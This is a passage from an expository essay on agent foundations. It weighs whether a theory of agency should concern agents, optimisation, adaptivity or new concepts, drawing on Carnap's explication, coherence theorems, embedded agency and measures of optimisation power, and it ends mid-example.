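# Should a theory of agency be about agents, or about optimisation, adaptivity or something else?

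## The question and the ideas it rests on

Agent foundations is a field that tries to work out what agents are and how they behave, using mathematics and philosophy. In the standard picture, an agent is a system with beliefs, preferences and a rule for choosing actions based on both, such as a person planning a journey. The object of a theory is the class of things or processes that its definitions pick out and its theorems are about. People in the field usually assume that agents are the right object for their theory, but understanding agents may require a theory of something else.

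The question came up almost in passing in August 2025, on the discussion forum LessWrong. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) explained why he proves theorems about agents and runs no experiments on them. His model is the study of computation. A computation is the same whether transistors or brass wheels carry it out, and once people had a definition that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could make progress without checking against the physical world. Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's day could have worked out the general nature of computation without knowing anything about transistors, had they seen an urgent need to. He expects the same approach to work for agents, and he wants to use the results to make powerful AI less dangerous. But he admits that researchers are "not totally sure which substrate independent thing it is" that they are studying, so they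 are still looking for the right mathematical objects.

Mateusz Bagiński took up the analogy in a comment under Altair's post. He wrote that agents might turn out to be like computation, or they might be more like the complex systems that people have to observe and simulate. He added in a footnote that the theory people need in order to understand agents "need not be a theory of agents". It could be about something broader, and his guesses were adaptivity and powerful optimisation processes. Or a new ontology (a new set of basic kinds of thing) could cut across the intuitive notion of agency and more or less dissolve it. *Ground of Agency/Mindness*, an unsigned web note, raises the same doubt and draws a comparison with the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's view that the so-called theory of computation is really a theory of effectiveness.

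There are four positions on this question. The first is that a general theory should be about agents. The second is that it should be about optimisation, roughly the tendency of a system to reach a small set of states from a large set of starting points. The third is that it should be about adaptivity, a system's capacity to change its behaviour when conditions change, so that it stays within the limits it needs or keeps succeeding. The fourth is that it should start from new basic concepts, which would split the everyday notion of an agent into several.

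### The standard picture of an agent

According to *Ground of Agency/Mindness*, decision theory describes an idealised agent by its probabilistic beliefs, utility function and policy. The beliefs assign a probability to each way the world might be. The utility function assigns each outcome, or each whole history of the world, a number for how much the agent values it. The policy is a rule for what the agent does after each history of inputs.

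Take a farmer with ripe wheat. If she harvests today she gets a modest crop, which she values at 60. If she waits a week and the weather stays dry, the crop is worth 100 to her; if a storm comes, it is worth 10. She puts the chance of a storm at 30 per cent. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the utility of each possible outcome $o$, weighted by how probable that outcome is given the action:

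$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, and harvesting today has 60, so an expected utility maximiser waits. Her policy also covers the forecasts she did not get. With these values, she should wait if the chance of a storm is below four in nine and harvest at once if it is above.

If the forecast worsens and she puts the chance of a storm at 50 per cent, the expected utility of waiting falls to 55 and she harvests. If the forecast stays at 30 per cent but she has debts and would lose the farm if the crop were ruined, she might value that outcome at −50. The expected utility of waiting is then also 55, and she harvests. A neighbour who sees her drive the combine out cannot tell whether she thinks a storm is more likely or has more to lose. Many combinations of belief and utility fit a single act, and to narrow them down an observer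 would have to see much more of her behaviour or examine the internal processes that produce it.

The term $P(o \mid a)$ in the formula raises a difficulty, because an action can cause an outcome or merely be evidence that the outcome is coming. Rival decision theories differ on which connection should count. The dispute is internal to the standard picture, since all of these theories still describe an agent by beliefs, values and a way of choosing.

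According to *Ground of Agency/Mindness*, the intuition behind this picture is that an agent robustly wants something, in the sense of effectively trying to get a lot of it, and maximising an expected value is a neat mathematical version of that. Several well-known theorems also derive the maximising form from more modest-looking assumptions about preference. But the same note lists other intuitions to start from, including self-maintenance, the capacity for thinking and learning, and responsiveness to reasons, and these may not all lead to the same formal object.

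### Dynamical systems and state space

Optimisation and adaptivity are easier to state in a different language, which comes from physics and has no agents in it at all.

A dynamical system is anything that has a state at each moment and a rule for how the state changes. The state is everything about the system's present condition that, under the rule, determines what happens next (or, if chance plays a part, how likely each outcome is). The state space is the set of all states the system could be in.

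A simple example is a ball rolling back and forth along one line through a bowl. Predicting its motion requires both its position and its velocity, so a photograph, which shows only position, is not enough. These two numbers describe the ball's state, so the state space is a plane, and each point on it is one possible state. As time passes, the ball's state traces a path through the plane. With friction, the path spirals inward and ends at the point that represents the ball at rest at the bottom.

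The rule can be even cruder. Let the state be a single number, and let the rule halve it at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_t$$

Starting from 8, the system goes to 4, 2, 1 and on towards zero. If a disturbance moves it from 1 to 6, it goes to 3, 1.5 and on towards zero again. Every starting number leads towards zero, and a disturbance only delays this. The basin of attraction of a set of target states is the set of starting states from which the system ends up in those targets. In the halving system, the basin is the whole state space. For a ball in a real bowl, the basin has an edge, because a ball that starts with enough speed goes over the rim and doesn't come back.

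The farmer is also a dynamical system, or part of one. A complete description of her farm's state would include the moisture in the wheat, the air pressure and the condition of every cell in her brain, but it would not list beliefs or utilities, or mark a boundary between the farmer and the field. Anyone who calls the farmer an agent has to either find these things in the state and the rule by which it changes, or add them as a convenient way of describing the whole. All four positions are compatible with this description of the farm, but they differ on which patterns in it deserve a name and a theory.

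### What makes a concept the right one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of explication is a more useful way to approach this question than asking what agents really are. Explication replaces a vague concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. Carnap described the method in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), also published in Czech as *O explikaci* (1968). Because the explicandum is vague, it makes little sense to ask whether the replacement is correct. One can ask only how satisfactory it is, and whether another would do better.

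Before replacing a word, we have to make clear which use of it we mean. Carnap thought philosophers often skip this step and start answering questions like "What is causality?" or "What is life?" at once. In his example, a person can helpfully explain that by "salt" they mean the stuff in the kitchen and not the wider class that chemists call salts, but the explication comes only when they replace the word with "sodium chloride". "What is an agent?" looks like the kind of question Carnap complained about. The word covers estate agents and cleaning agents as well as farmers, and even among the uses that matter here, it is unclear whether a bacterium counts as an agent.

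Carnap then gave four requirements for the new concept:

1. Similarity to the old concept. In most cases where people used the old concept they should be able to use the new one, though considerable differences are allowable.
2. Exactness. Explicit rules, such as a definition, must govern its use and tie it into a system of other scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness. It should help people to state many general truths: empirical laws if the concept is empirical, theorems if it is logical.
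4. Simplicity. This matters least, and mostly serves to choose between concepts that do about equally well on the rest.

They are all matters of degree, as Georg Brun (2015) stresses in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, and we have to judge them by the job the new concept will do in the theory.

Carnap's main example is "fish". The word once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, and traces of that use survive in "starfish", "crayfish" and "shellfish", as The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* points out. People who called whales and seals fish in this sense were not mistaken. Zoologists then adopted a narrower concept that covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and breathe through gills, which excludes whales and seals. Carnap calls this concept *piscis* to distinguish it from the older one. Discoveries about animals motivated the change,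 but it was a change to the rules of a language.

The zoologists could have defined an equally exact concept that kept whales and seals and so stayed much closer to ordinary speech. They gave up some of that similarity for fruitfulness, because biologists can say many general things about cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, whereas animals that live in water have rather little else in common. In the dispute about agency, a precise definition of "agent" or "optimiser" is therefore weak evidence that the concept is a good one, since almost anyone with some mathematics can produce such a definition. The concept's value depends on how many general truths one can state about the things it picks out.

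Fruitfulness is hard to measure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* notes that Carnap gave no way of counting laws, and trivial rewording can turn one law into any number of them. We therefore have to use some judgement about which laws are worth having.

The concept of fish became narrower, but most of the candidates here are broader than agency, so Carnap's example of heat fits them better. "Warm" sorts things into two groups, "warmer than" puts them in order, and temperature gives each of them a number, including things that nobody would call warm. A theory of optimisation might relate to agency roughly as a theory of temperature relates to warmth, with agents towards one end of a scale.

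There is also a precedent for splitting up a concept. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes how Carnap found that "confirms" can express two concepts. Evidence $E$ may make a hypothesis $H$ probable, so that $P(H \mid E)$ passes some threshold, or it may make $H$ more probable than before, so that $P(H \mid E) > P(H)$. A finding that raises a hypothesis's probability from 10 per cent to 30 per cent confirms it in the second sense but still leaves it improbable. Principles that each sound obvious had together implied the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Some of these principles are true of one concept and some of the other, so the absurdity went away once Carnap separated the two. People who want to dissolve the concept of agency hope to find similar puzzles, which persist only because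 one word stands for several concepts.

Peter Strawson objected to the whole method in 1963, writing that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is to "change the subject" rather than solve the philosophical problem. Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise, so nothing of value is lost when they disappear. That seems right for some problems but too quick for others. Someone who asks what makes a person an agent and gets a theory that treats people and marbles alike has some reason to be dissatisfied. Carnap's similarity requirement is meant to limit this problem, but it is loose. The old concept can also stay in use alongside the new one; Brun remarks, for example, that fishmongers get along perfectly well with the everyday concept "fish".

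### Seven test cases

Carnap advised clarifying a vague concept by giving examples of what falls under it and what doesn't. Seven examples are enough for agency. Some are clear cases, and others are included because they cause problems for a particular kind of definition.

A ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, and returns there after a push. Hardly anyone would call the ball an agent, but a definition of agency that requires only target states and resistance to disturbance would count it as one.

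A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle even when someone shakes it. The cap makes this outcome far more likely than it would otherwise be, just by staying in place. This is awkward for anyone who wants to measure optimisation by the difference a thing makes, because that measure would count the cap as an optimiser.

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off. The standard picture of agency fits it easily, with the reading as the belief, closeness to the setting as the utility, and the switch carrying out the policy. People disagree about whether this easy fit is evidence that the thermostat is an agent or that the standard picture is too broad.

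Natural selection has produced agents, as well as eyes and wings that look like the work of a designer with a purpose. But it is a process spread over populations and generations, with no foresight and no organ that stores a model of the world, so a theory of agents might leave it out.

An ant colony finds food and reorganises itself when conditions change, though no single ant directs it. *A Phylogeny of Agents* uses the colony to show that different sciences classify the same thing differently. Economic models accurately predict its foraging, biology explains how it adapts to its surroundings, and cognitive science accounts for its ability to solve hard optimisation problems. Each discipline has evidence for its description, but they describe different kinds of agent.

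The next example is a giant lookup table that plays perfect chess. It pairs every position that can arise with a best move, and a simple device finds the entry and plays it. Nobody is going to build one. Each of a board's 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so a crude upper limit on the number of positions is 13⁶⁴, or around 10⁷¹. The table's play would be flawless, but nothing inside it would plan or weigh one move against another during the game. Any search took place earlier, when someone filled in the entries. People who judge agency by behaviour will therefore disagree about the table with people who judge it by what goes on inside.

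Any of these six verdicts could be revised. Zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish, and a theory of optimisation may likewise count the ball as an optimiser if the laws this makes possible justify the odd classification.

The seventh case is a person, the one a theory of agency most needs to cover. An anonymous commenter under Altair's post observed that human beings are well approximated as agents in some respects and badly in others, and suggested that telling those respects apart may be the most important task for agent foundations.

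## The case for a theory of agents

A good reason to build the theory on agents is that people have already proved theorems about them, which matters a lot by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness. The best known are coherence theorems, which show that any system whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. People who rely on these theorems usually add that a system that breaks the conditions wastes resources or lets others take them. If so, competition should push capable systems towards the standard picture of an agent, whatever they are made of.

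### From consistent preferences to expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard coherence theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70 per cent chance of a full harvest and a 30 per cent chance of a ruined one. Write $X \succ Y$ for "the system prefers X to Y", and $pX + (1-p)Z$ for a gamble that yields X with probability $p$ and Z otherwise. There are four axioms:

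1. Completeness. Given any two prospects, the system prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity. If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z.
3. Independence. If $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for any Z and any $p$ above zero. Mixing the same third prospect into both sides doesn't change the ranking.
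4. Continuity. If $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

If a system's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function $u$ that gives each outcome a number, such that the system ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

$$\sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

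The preferences settle these numbers completely, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

We can work out the numbers from the choices of the farmer with the ripe wheat. Suppose we know only that she waits if the chance of a storm is below four in nine and harvests at once if it is above. She is then indifferent between waiting and harvesting when the chance is exactly four in nine. If we value the full crop at 100 and the storm-damaged one at 10, the modest crop she could have today must be worth 5/9 × 100 + 4/9 × 10 = 60. This number summarises her choices, and she need not have felt or calculated it.

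Money-pump arguments are meant to show why anyone should obey the axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a dean in 1955 who offers a candidate three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. He starts with A, and the dean charges him $20 for each swap. He pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

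An obvious objection is that a candidate who knows what offers are coming would not accept every swap. He can reason backwards from the last offer, where he would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave him with A and less money. He likes C better than that, so he would turn the second swap down. He pays for the first swap, gets C, which he preferred to A, and stops.

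Gustafsson replies by rearranging the offers. The dean now announces the whole scheme in advance:

1. He first offers to let the candidate keep A, with no further offers, for a small fee.
2. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B free of charge.
3. If he refuses that too, the dean offers to swap A for C, also free.

The candidate would take C at the third offer. At the second he is therefore choosing between B and C, and he would take B. So at the first he is choosing between B and A with a fee, and he pays the fee. Foresight doesn't help him here, because he could keep A without a fee only by refusing all three offers, and he knows his later preferences would lead him to accept one.

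Gustafsson thinks there are compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. The arguments also need assumptions. A comment under the forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* lists some: there must be a slightly worse version of A that the candidate still prefers to B, and his past trades must not change what he wants now. It also notes that some defenders don't care whether anybody will really run the pump, since they take the mere possibility as a sign of inconsistent preferences.

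The theorem applies only to systems that satisfy its axioms, and it does not show that any person, ant colony or company does. The risk of being money-pumped is a reason to satisfy them, but the reason is only as strong as the risk. A bacterium with cyclic preferences can't be money-pumped if nothing in its pond can offer it trades. Another worry is that, with enough freedom in describing outcomes, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even where the axioms hold, the theorem implies nothing about what goes on inside the system.

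### Agents as an arrangement of parts

Altair and his research group, Dovetail, want a theory of agents' internal structure. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair described an agent as something that more or less maximises a utility function, with something like a world model and something like a boundary with inputs and outputs. Dovetail's web page *Ideal agent* (undated) names three parts: a representation of values, a world model, and planning. The group points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's description of a utility maximiser is purely behavioural, and covers separate choices rather than behaviour over time. Dovetail's researchers use the term to mean an algorithm that maximises utility by construction. On this view the giant chess table is not an agent, however well it plays, because it contains no planning.

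The structural view also allows the opposite case, a system that has all the parts of an agent and achieves nothing. Another Dovetail page, *Unsuccessful agents*, describes four kinds of environment in which this would happen. Suppose an engineer writes a program that models a greenhouse, values ripe tomatoes and searches for the best watering schedule. The program might have no inputs or outputs because somebody forgot to plug in its cables. It might have good sensors for everything except the tomatoes. Its models might be too simple to fit this greenhouse even roughly. Or the greenhouse might belong to a saboteur who works out the program's goal and arranges the opposite. The tomatoes die in all four cases, even though an identical copy of the program is growing them successfully in the greenhouse next door.

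Dovetail's researchers think that the program is an agent in both greenhouses and that a formal definition should detect it in both. This seems right, because if agency depended on results, we could remove the program's agency by moving it next door and restore it by moving it back, without changing its code. We would also miss the useful fact that the tomatoes would probably recover if the saboteur left. A purely behavioural concept, which considers only what a system does and achieves where it is, cannot count the program as an agent in the saboteur's greenhouse.

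But the group calls these environments an edge case, and says the generalisation that agents are a type of optimiser is otherwise robust. If agents are a type of optimiser, somebody could accept everything in the structural view and still want a general theory of optimisation, with agents as a special case. The structural view also leaves unsolved the hard problem of identifying an agent's parts when nobody has labelled them. The greenhouse program has a world model because its author wrote one and labelled it, but an ant colony has no such labels. Altair's open questions include how to tell whether a machine-learning system is or contains an agent.

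### An experiment that detects agents

A definition based on behaviour does better if it also covers what the system would do in other circumstances. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They contrast a firm with a rock. A firm sets the price that brings in the most profit, and it would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

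To turn this into an experiment, the researchers use causal models, which are diagrams with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences. They pair each ordinary variable with a second one that represents its mechanism, the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. An experimenter can then change a rule, as well as a value, and see whether any other rule changes in response.

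Their worked example is a mouse that stands on the middle one of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise on the left. A step to the right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and a step to the left with probability 0.3, so the mouse steps right. It steps left instead if the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, or if the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. Either change swaps the two probabilities. The rule for the mouse's steps therefore depends on the rules for the cheese and the ice, which marks the step as a decision.

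The method can also separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. Changes in the rule for getting cheese matter to the mouse in their own right, so the method labels cheese as the goal.

On a thermostat the test goes as follows:

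1. Choose the variables. Here they are whether the thermostat turns the heater on, what the heater does to the room, and how close the room is to the set temperature.
2. Record the policy. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room is colder than the setting.
3. Change the mechanism, so that the heater cools the room when it is on.
4. Check whether the policy has changed. An existing thermostat still turns the heater on in a cold room, and the room gets colder. The policy is the same as before, so the thermostat is not an agent.
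5. Repeat the test on a larger system that includes the thermostat's designers. If they had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. This time the policy changes, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished program, whose policy is fixed, generally isn't. They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. By the same reasoning, the chess table together with whoever filled it in would presumably be an agent, and perhaps natural selection would be too, since a population will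 usually evolve different traits if the effects of its existing ones change.

Under this definition, an agent is a system that adapts, with no mention of beliefs or utilities, so someone who wants to build the theory on adaptivity can claim the paper as support. But the condition is stricter than the everyday idea of adapting, because the system's policy itself must change. A thermostat doesn't meet it, because its response to the cold is already part of its policy.

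A defender of agents can answer that adaptivity is only the test here, and that the test detects decisions and goals, the familiar parts of an agent. This is partly right, since Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right decisions and goals. But the proof assumes that the agents in the system already maximise expected utility in every situation. The method can go wrong when its assumptions don't hold. For example, if a person and a robot share a single goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. The results also depend on which variables the modeller puts in the diagram. If the modeller leaves out a decision but includes the variables it directly affects, the method labels those variables as decisions.

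### Agents inside the world they act on

A modeller who draws such a diagram has already separated the system's actions from everything else. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that current theories of rational agency nearly always rely on such a separation, and that no real agent has it. They illustrate this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is playing real life. She is part of the world she wants to change, so she has no controller, and her actions are facts about that world too. She is smaller than the world and can't store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can improve herself but can also go wrong from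 within.

The most complete mathematical theory of an agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, describes someone like Alexei. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI itself, so it can't be part of any of the worlds it considers.

Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulties into four areas, which they regard as tangled together:

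- Decision theory. Emmy will take only one action. What does it mean for that action to be better than the ones she doesn't take?
- Embedded world-models. Bayesian reasoning, the usual method of learning from evidence, starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts its confidence among them as observations come in. Many of its guarantees require the truth to be on the list. Emmy's head is too small to hold the truth, and without it her probabilities may swing back and forth for ever.
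- Robust delegation. Emmy may want to build a more intelligent successor, or become one. She decides what to build, but she has to make sure that something cleverer than she is will still serve her goals.
- Subsystem alignment. If Emmy wants to save the world and sets up a part of herself that only tries to make money, that part may suggest plans that make money and destroy the world.

The five-and-ten problem shows how bad the trouble in decision theory can get. An agent may take either $5 or $10, and all it cares about is money. Let the agent be a program that has access to its own source code and to the code of its small universe, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. Call the amount it takes $A$ and the amount it receives $U$. The program spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form

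$$(A = 5 \rightarrow U = x) \;\wedge\; (A = 10 \rightarrow U = y)$$

If the program finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the rule looks safe because $5 is less than $10.

To see why, let $P$ be the statement that if the agent takes 5 it receives 5, and if it takes 10 it receives 0.

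1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof. The program will eventually find it, and since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true, because the universe pays 5.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent does not take 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The program can work this out for itself from the two pieces of code.
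5. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, anything that can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$. With $\Box$ for "it is provable that", this is $\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$.
6. Therefore $P$ does have a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.

There is no logical mistake here. $P$ is true, but only because the program acts on it. More thinking time won't help either, since the extra time lets the program find the proof.

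The usual formula for expected utility has a related problem. If an agent is certain it will not take the $10, it gives that action a probability of zero, so the probability of any outcome given the action, $P(o \mid a)$, is 0/0, which is undefined. A little uncertainty doesn't always fix this. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, a robot almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case many other things would go wrong too. The robot concludes that going right is dangerous and keeps going left, even though the danger it expects comes from the damage rather than the path.

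Forcing the agent to act at random now and then gives it real evidence about its other options, but a random act can have different consequences from a habit. For example, someone applying to be a security guard may be interviewed by an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a single random theft, but would spot an applicant who steals as a matter of policy.

### A market with no utility function

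Markets raise a different problem from embedded agency, which is about where the agent is. Markets seem to pass the money-pump test without having a utility function. The researcher John Wentworth became interested in this when he asked what the world's financial markets maximise. A large market is very hard to trick out of its money, so a loose reading of the coherence theorems suggests that it must be maximising something.

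Suppose a market has two traders, ten loaves of bread and ten cheeses. Ann will give up a cheese for two loaves, but Ben wants at least four. If Ann owns everything and an outsider offers three loaves for a cheese, the market accepts and ends up with thirteen loaves and nine cheeses. If Ben owns everything, the market refuses the same offer. Had Ben started with thirteen loaves and nine cheeses, he would gladly have made the opposite trade. So the market ranks the same two stocks of food in opposite orders depending on who owns them, and no utility function over the stock can fit both. The outsider can't exploit this, because he could reverse the first trade at a profit only if Ann's goods passed to Ben in between, and Ann won't give them away. Real wealth is spread more evenly than this, but its distribution still depends on past trades and affects which offers a market accepts.

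If we describe the outcomes more fully, including who owns what, the contradiction disappears. But the market then has no preference between Ann owning everything and Ben owning everything, because whoever owns everything would refuse the change. Its preferences therefore violate completeness, and an argument against cyclic preferences doesn't show that they should be complete.

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives a simpler example. Two people share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. One likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. The other likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They refuse to swap mushroom and anchovy in either direction, and likewise anchovy and pepperoni, but both are happy to go from mushroom to pepperoni. If their refusals meant that the toppings had equal utility, all three would be equal, but pepperoni must have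 higher utility than mushroom because they accept that swap. So the pair has no utility function. Yet nobody can pump money out of them, since they accept only swaps that both of them like.

Wentworth used to conclude from cases like this that a committee of agents is often a better model than a single agent. Nate Soares, who also works on agent foundations, persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts. The two committee members could sign one before any offers arrive. One gives up the veto on going from mushroom to anchovy, and the other gives up the veto on going from anchovy to pepperoni. They can make each promise binding only with a certain probability, and choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They then get pepperoni some of the times when they would have got mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If both promises take effect,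 the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy above mushroom, and so has a utility function.

Without the contract, the pair passed up a sure gain, even though no outsider could exploit them. Being impossible to exploit therefore doesn't guarantee that a system takes every sure gain, and deriving a utility function requires both properties.

### Repairing the theory of agents

A defender of agents can treat all of this as a list of problems to solve. The contract is a good example, since what looked like a reason to give up on utility functions turned out to be a fact about what sensible agents would do next. Demski and Garrabrant take a similar attitude to embedded agency. They want to understand Emmy as fully as they understand Alexei, and they describe the four areas as parts of one subject. They also consider the suggestion that the five-and-ten problem is badly posed. On this view, whoever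 sets up a decision problem has already cut an agent-shaped hole in the universe, so there may be no right answer about what would have happened otherwise. They reply that intelligent agents do something in the real world to make decisions, and that people take the $10 without trouble. A theory that dropped the concept of an agent would still have to explain how people do this.

This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the matter, because it is hard to tell in advance whether an anomaly can be explained within the existing theory or requires a new one. Astronomers kept Newton's theory when Uranus departed from its predicted path, and they found Neptune. They also looked for a hidden planet to explain Mercury's departure from its predicted path, but explaining it required a different theory of gravity.

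The repair for markets has gaps too. Wentworth and Lorell present it as the core of an argument, not a rigorous proof. It assumes that both people expect the same offers, and that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Most economists deny that a typical real market behaves like a single maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell reply that, if so, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts. Perhaps, but arranging contracts is expensive, and the gains may not cover the cost. Cells that compete for sugar inside a body can't sign contracts at all. If most of the systems we care about are like the pair before the contract, a theory of complete preferences describes an ideal that few of them reach.

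Demski and Garrabrant offer no solution to the five-and-ten problem. They note that game theorists, who need many agents in one world, divide that world into agents and everything else and treat the agents specially. Demski and Garrabrant consider this almost as bad as putting the agent outside the world. A theory of embedded agents would have to explain what makes one part of the physical world an agent and the rest its environment. It can't take the idea of an agent for granted, so its most basic concepts would have to be about something else.

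## The case for a theory of optimisation

A theory of optimisation starts with results and leaves open what, if anything, is aiming at them. A full-grown tree, a finished house and a correct square root are all very particular arrangements of matter. Some process reliably produces each, but only the house needs someone with a plan. If one concept covers all three, its laws will also hold for agents, and we can state them without first dividing the world into agents and everything else. In *Draft introduction to optimization*, Altair describes optimisation as a statistical phenomenon. He thinks it is not obvious from the laws of physics but can still determine what happens to the system in which it arises.

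### Hitting a small target

One way to define optimisation is by how small a target a process hits. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of this. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and some way of saying how large a set of outcomes is. For a finite list, counting will do. Take the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached, and then take the negative logarithm to base 2:

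$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

Suppose the farmer has ten fields and can sow each with either wheat or barley. She has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans, and we rank them by how much food they produce. If her plan is the fourth best, then four of the 1,024 plans, counting her own, are at least as good. That is one in 256, and since 256 = 2⁸, her optimisation power is 8 bits. The best plan would score 10 bits, and a plan halfway down the list would score 1. Each extra bit halves the share of plans that are at least as good. If she had tossed a coin for each field, she would have had one chance in 256 of doing at least as well.

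The formula contains no beliefs and no policy, so it applies just as well to a population of bacteria. It does need a ranking of outcomes, and any outcome comes top of some ranking. For example, a random-looking string produced by thirty coin tosses could be exactly what somebody wanted. Yudkowsky replies that we should attribute a goal to a system only if this lets us describe and predict events more briefly. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because mentioning a goal wouldn't shorten the description "it always lands heads". Goals become useful when we can't predict a system's individual steps but can predict where it will end up, even if we interfere with it.

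He also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser was at work. But a commenter pointed out that if every optimiser we know of would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

### The bottle cap and the liver

A closely related view is that a system optimises an outcome to the extent that the outcome is much better than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) gives two counterexamples, the bottle cap, which he credits to Abram Demski, and his own liver. By this test his liver is optimising his bank balance, because without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer.

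Yudkowsky's condition about brief descriptions excludes the cap, which we can describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. It is less effective at excluding the liver, because any accurate description of a liver is long. Filan also worries that, under this condition, a clumsy optimiser would stop counting as one as soon as we had read its code and could predict its mistakes.

He later noticed that the comparison can also fail in the opposite direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a kind of case that philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided. Suppose a pump keeps a cellar dry, and a second pump will start if the first one stops. The cellar would be just as dry without the first pump, even though that pump is removing all the water.

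Filan concluded that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings. One reason to want a definition is to avoid running dangerous programs, so ideally we could tell from a program's code whether it optimises before we run it. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* quotes a well-known definition from Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, which says that an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. This excludes the cap and the liver. But natural selection fits the definition awkwardly, because nothing in a population of moths represents an objective. The definition is also close to the structural view of agents, so it gives up much of the breadth that made optimisation attractive.

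### Systems that get back on course

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) studies the whole physical system, including both what optimises and what is being optimised, instead of trying to pick out the part that optimises. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from anywhere in its basin of attraction into a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it along the way.

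He asks us to imagine a sealed chamber containing a team of builders and their food, bricks and blueprint. Left alone, the contents tend to turn into a house. If someone removes a wall, the builders put it back. We can describe all this without drawing a boundary between the builders and the building site.

His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two. It looks for the lowest point of the function $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x^2 = 2$. At each step it works out the slope at its current estimate, $4x(x^2-2)$, and moves a thousandth of that amount downhill:

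$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

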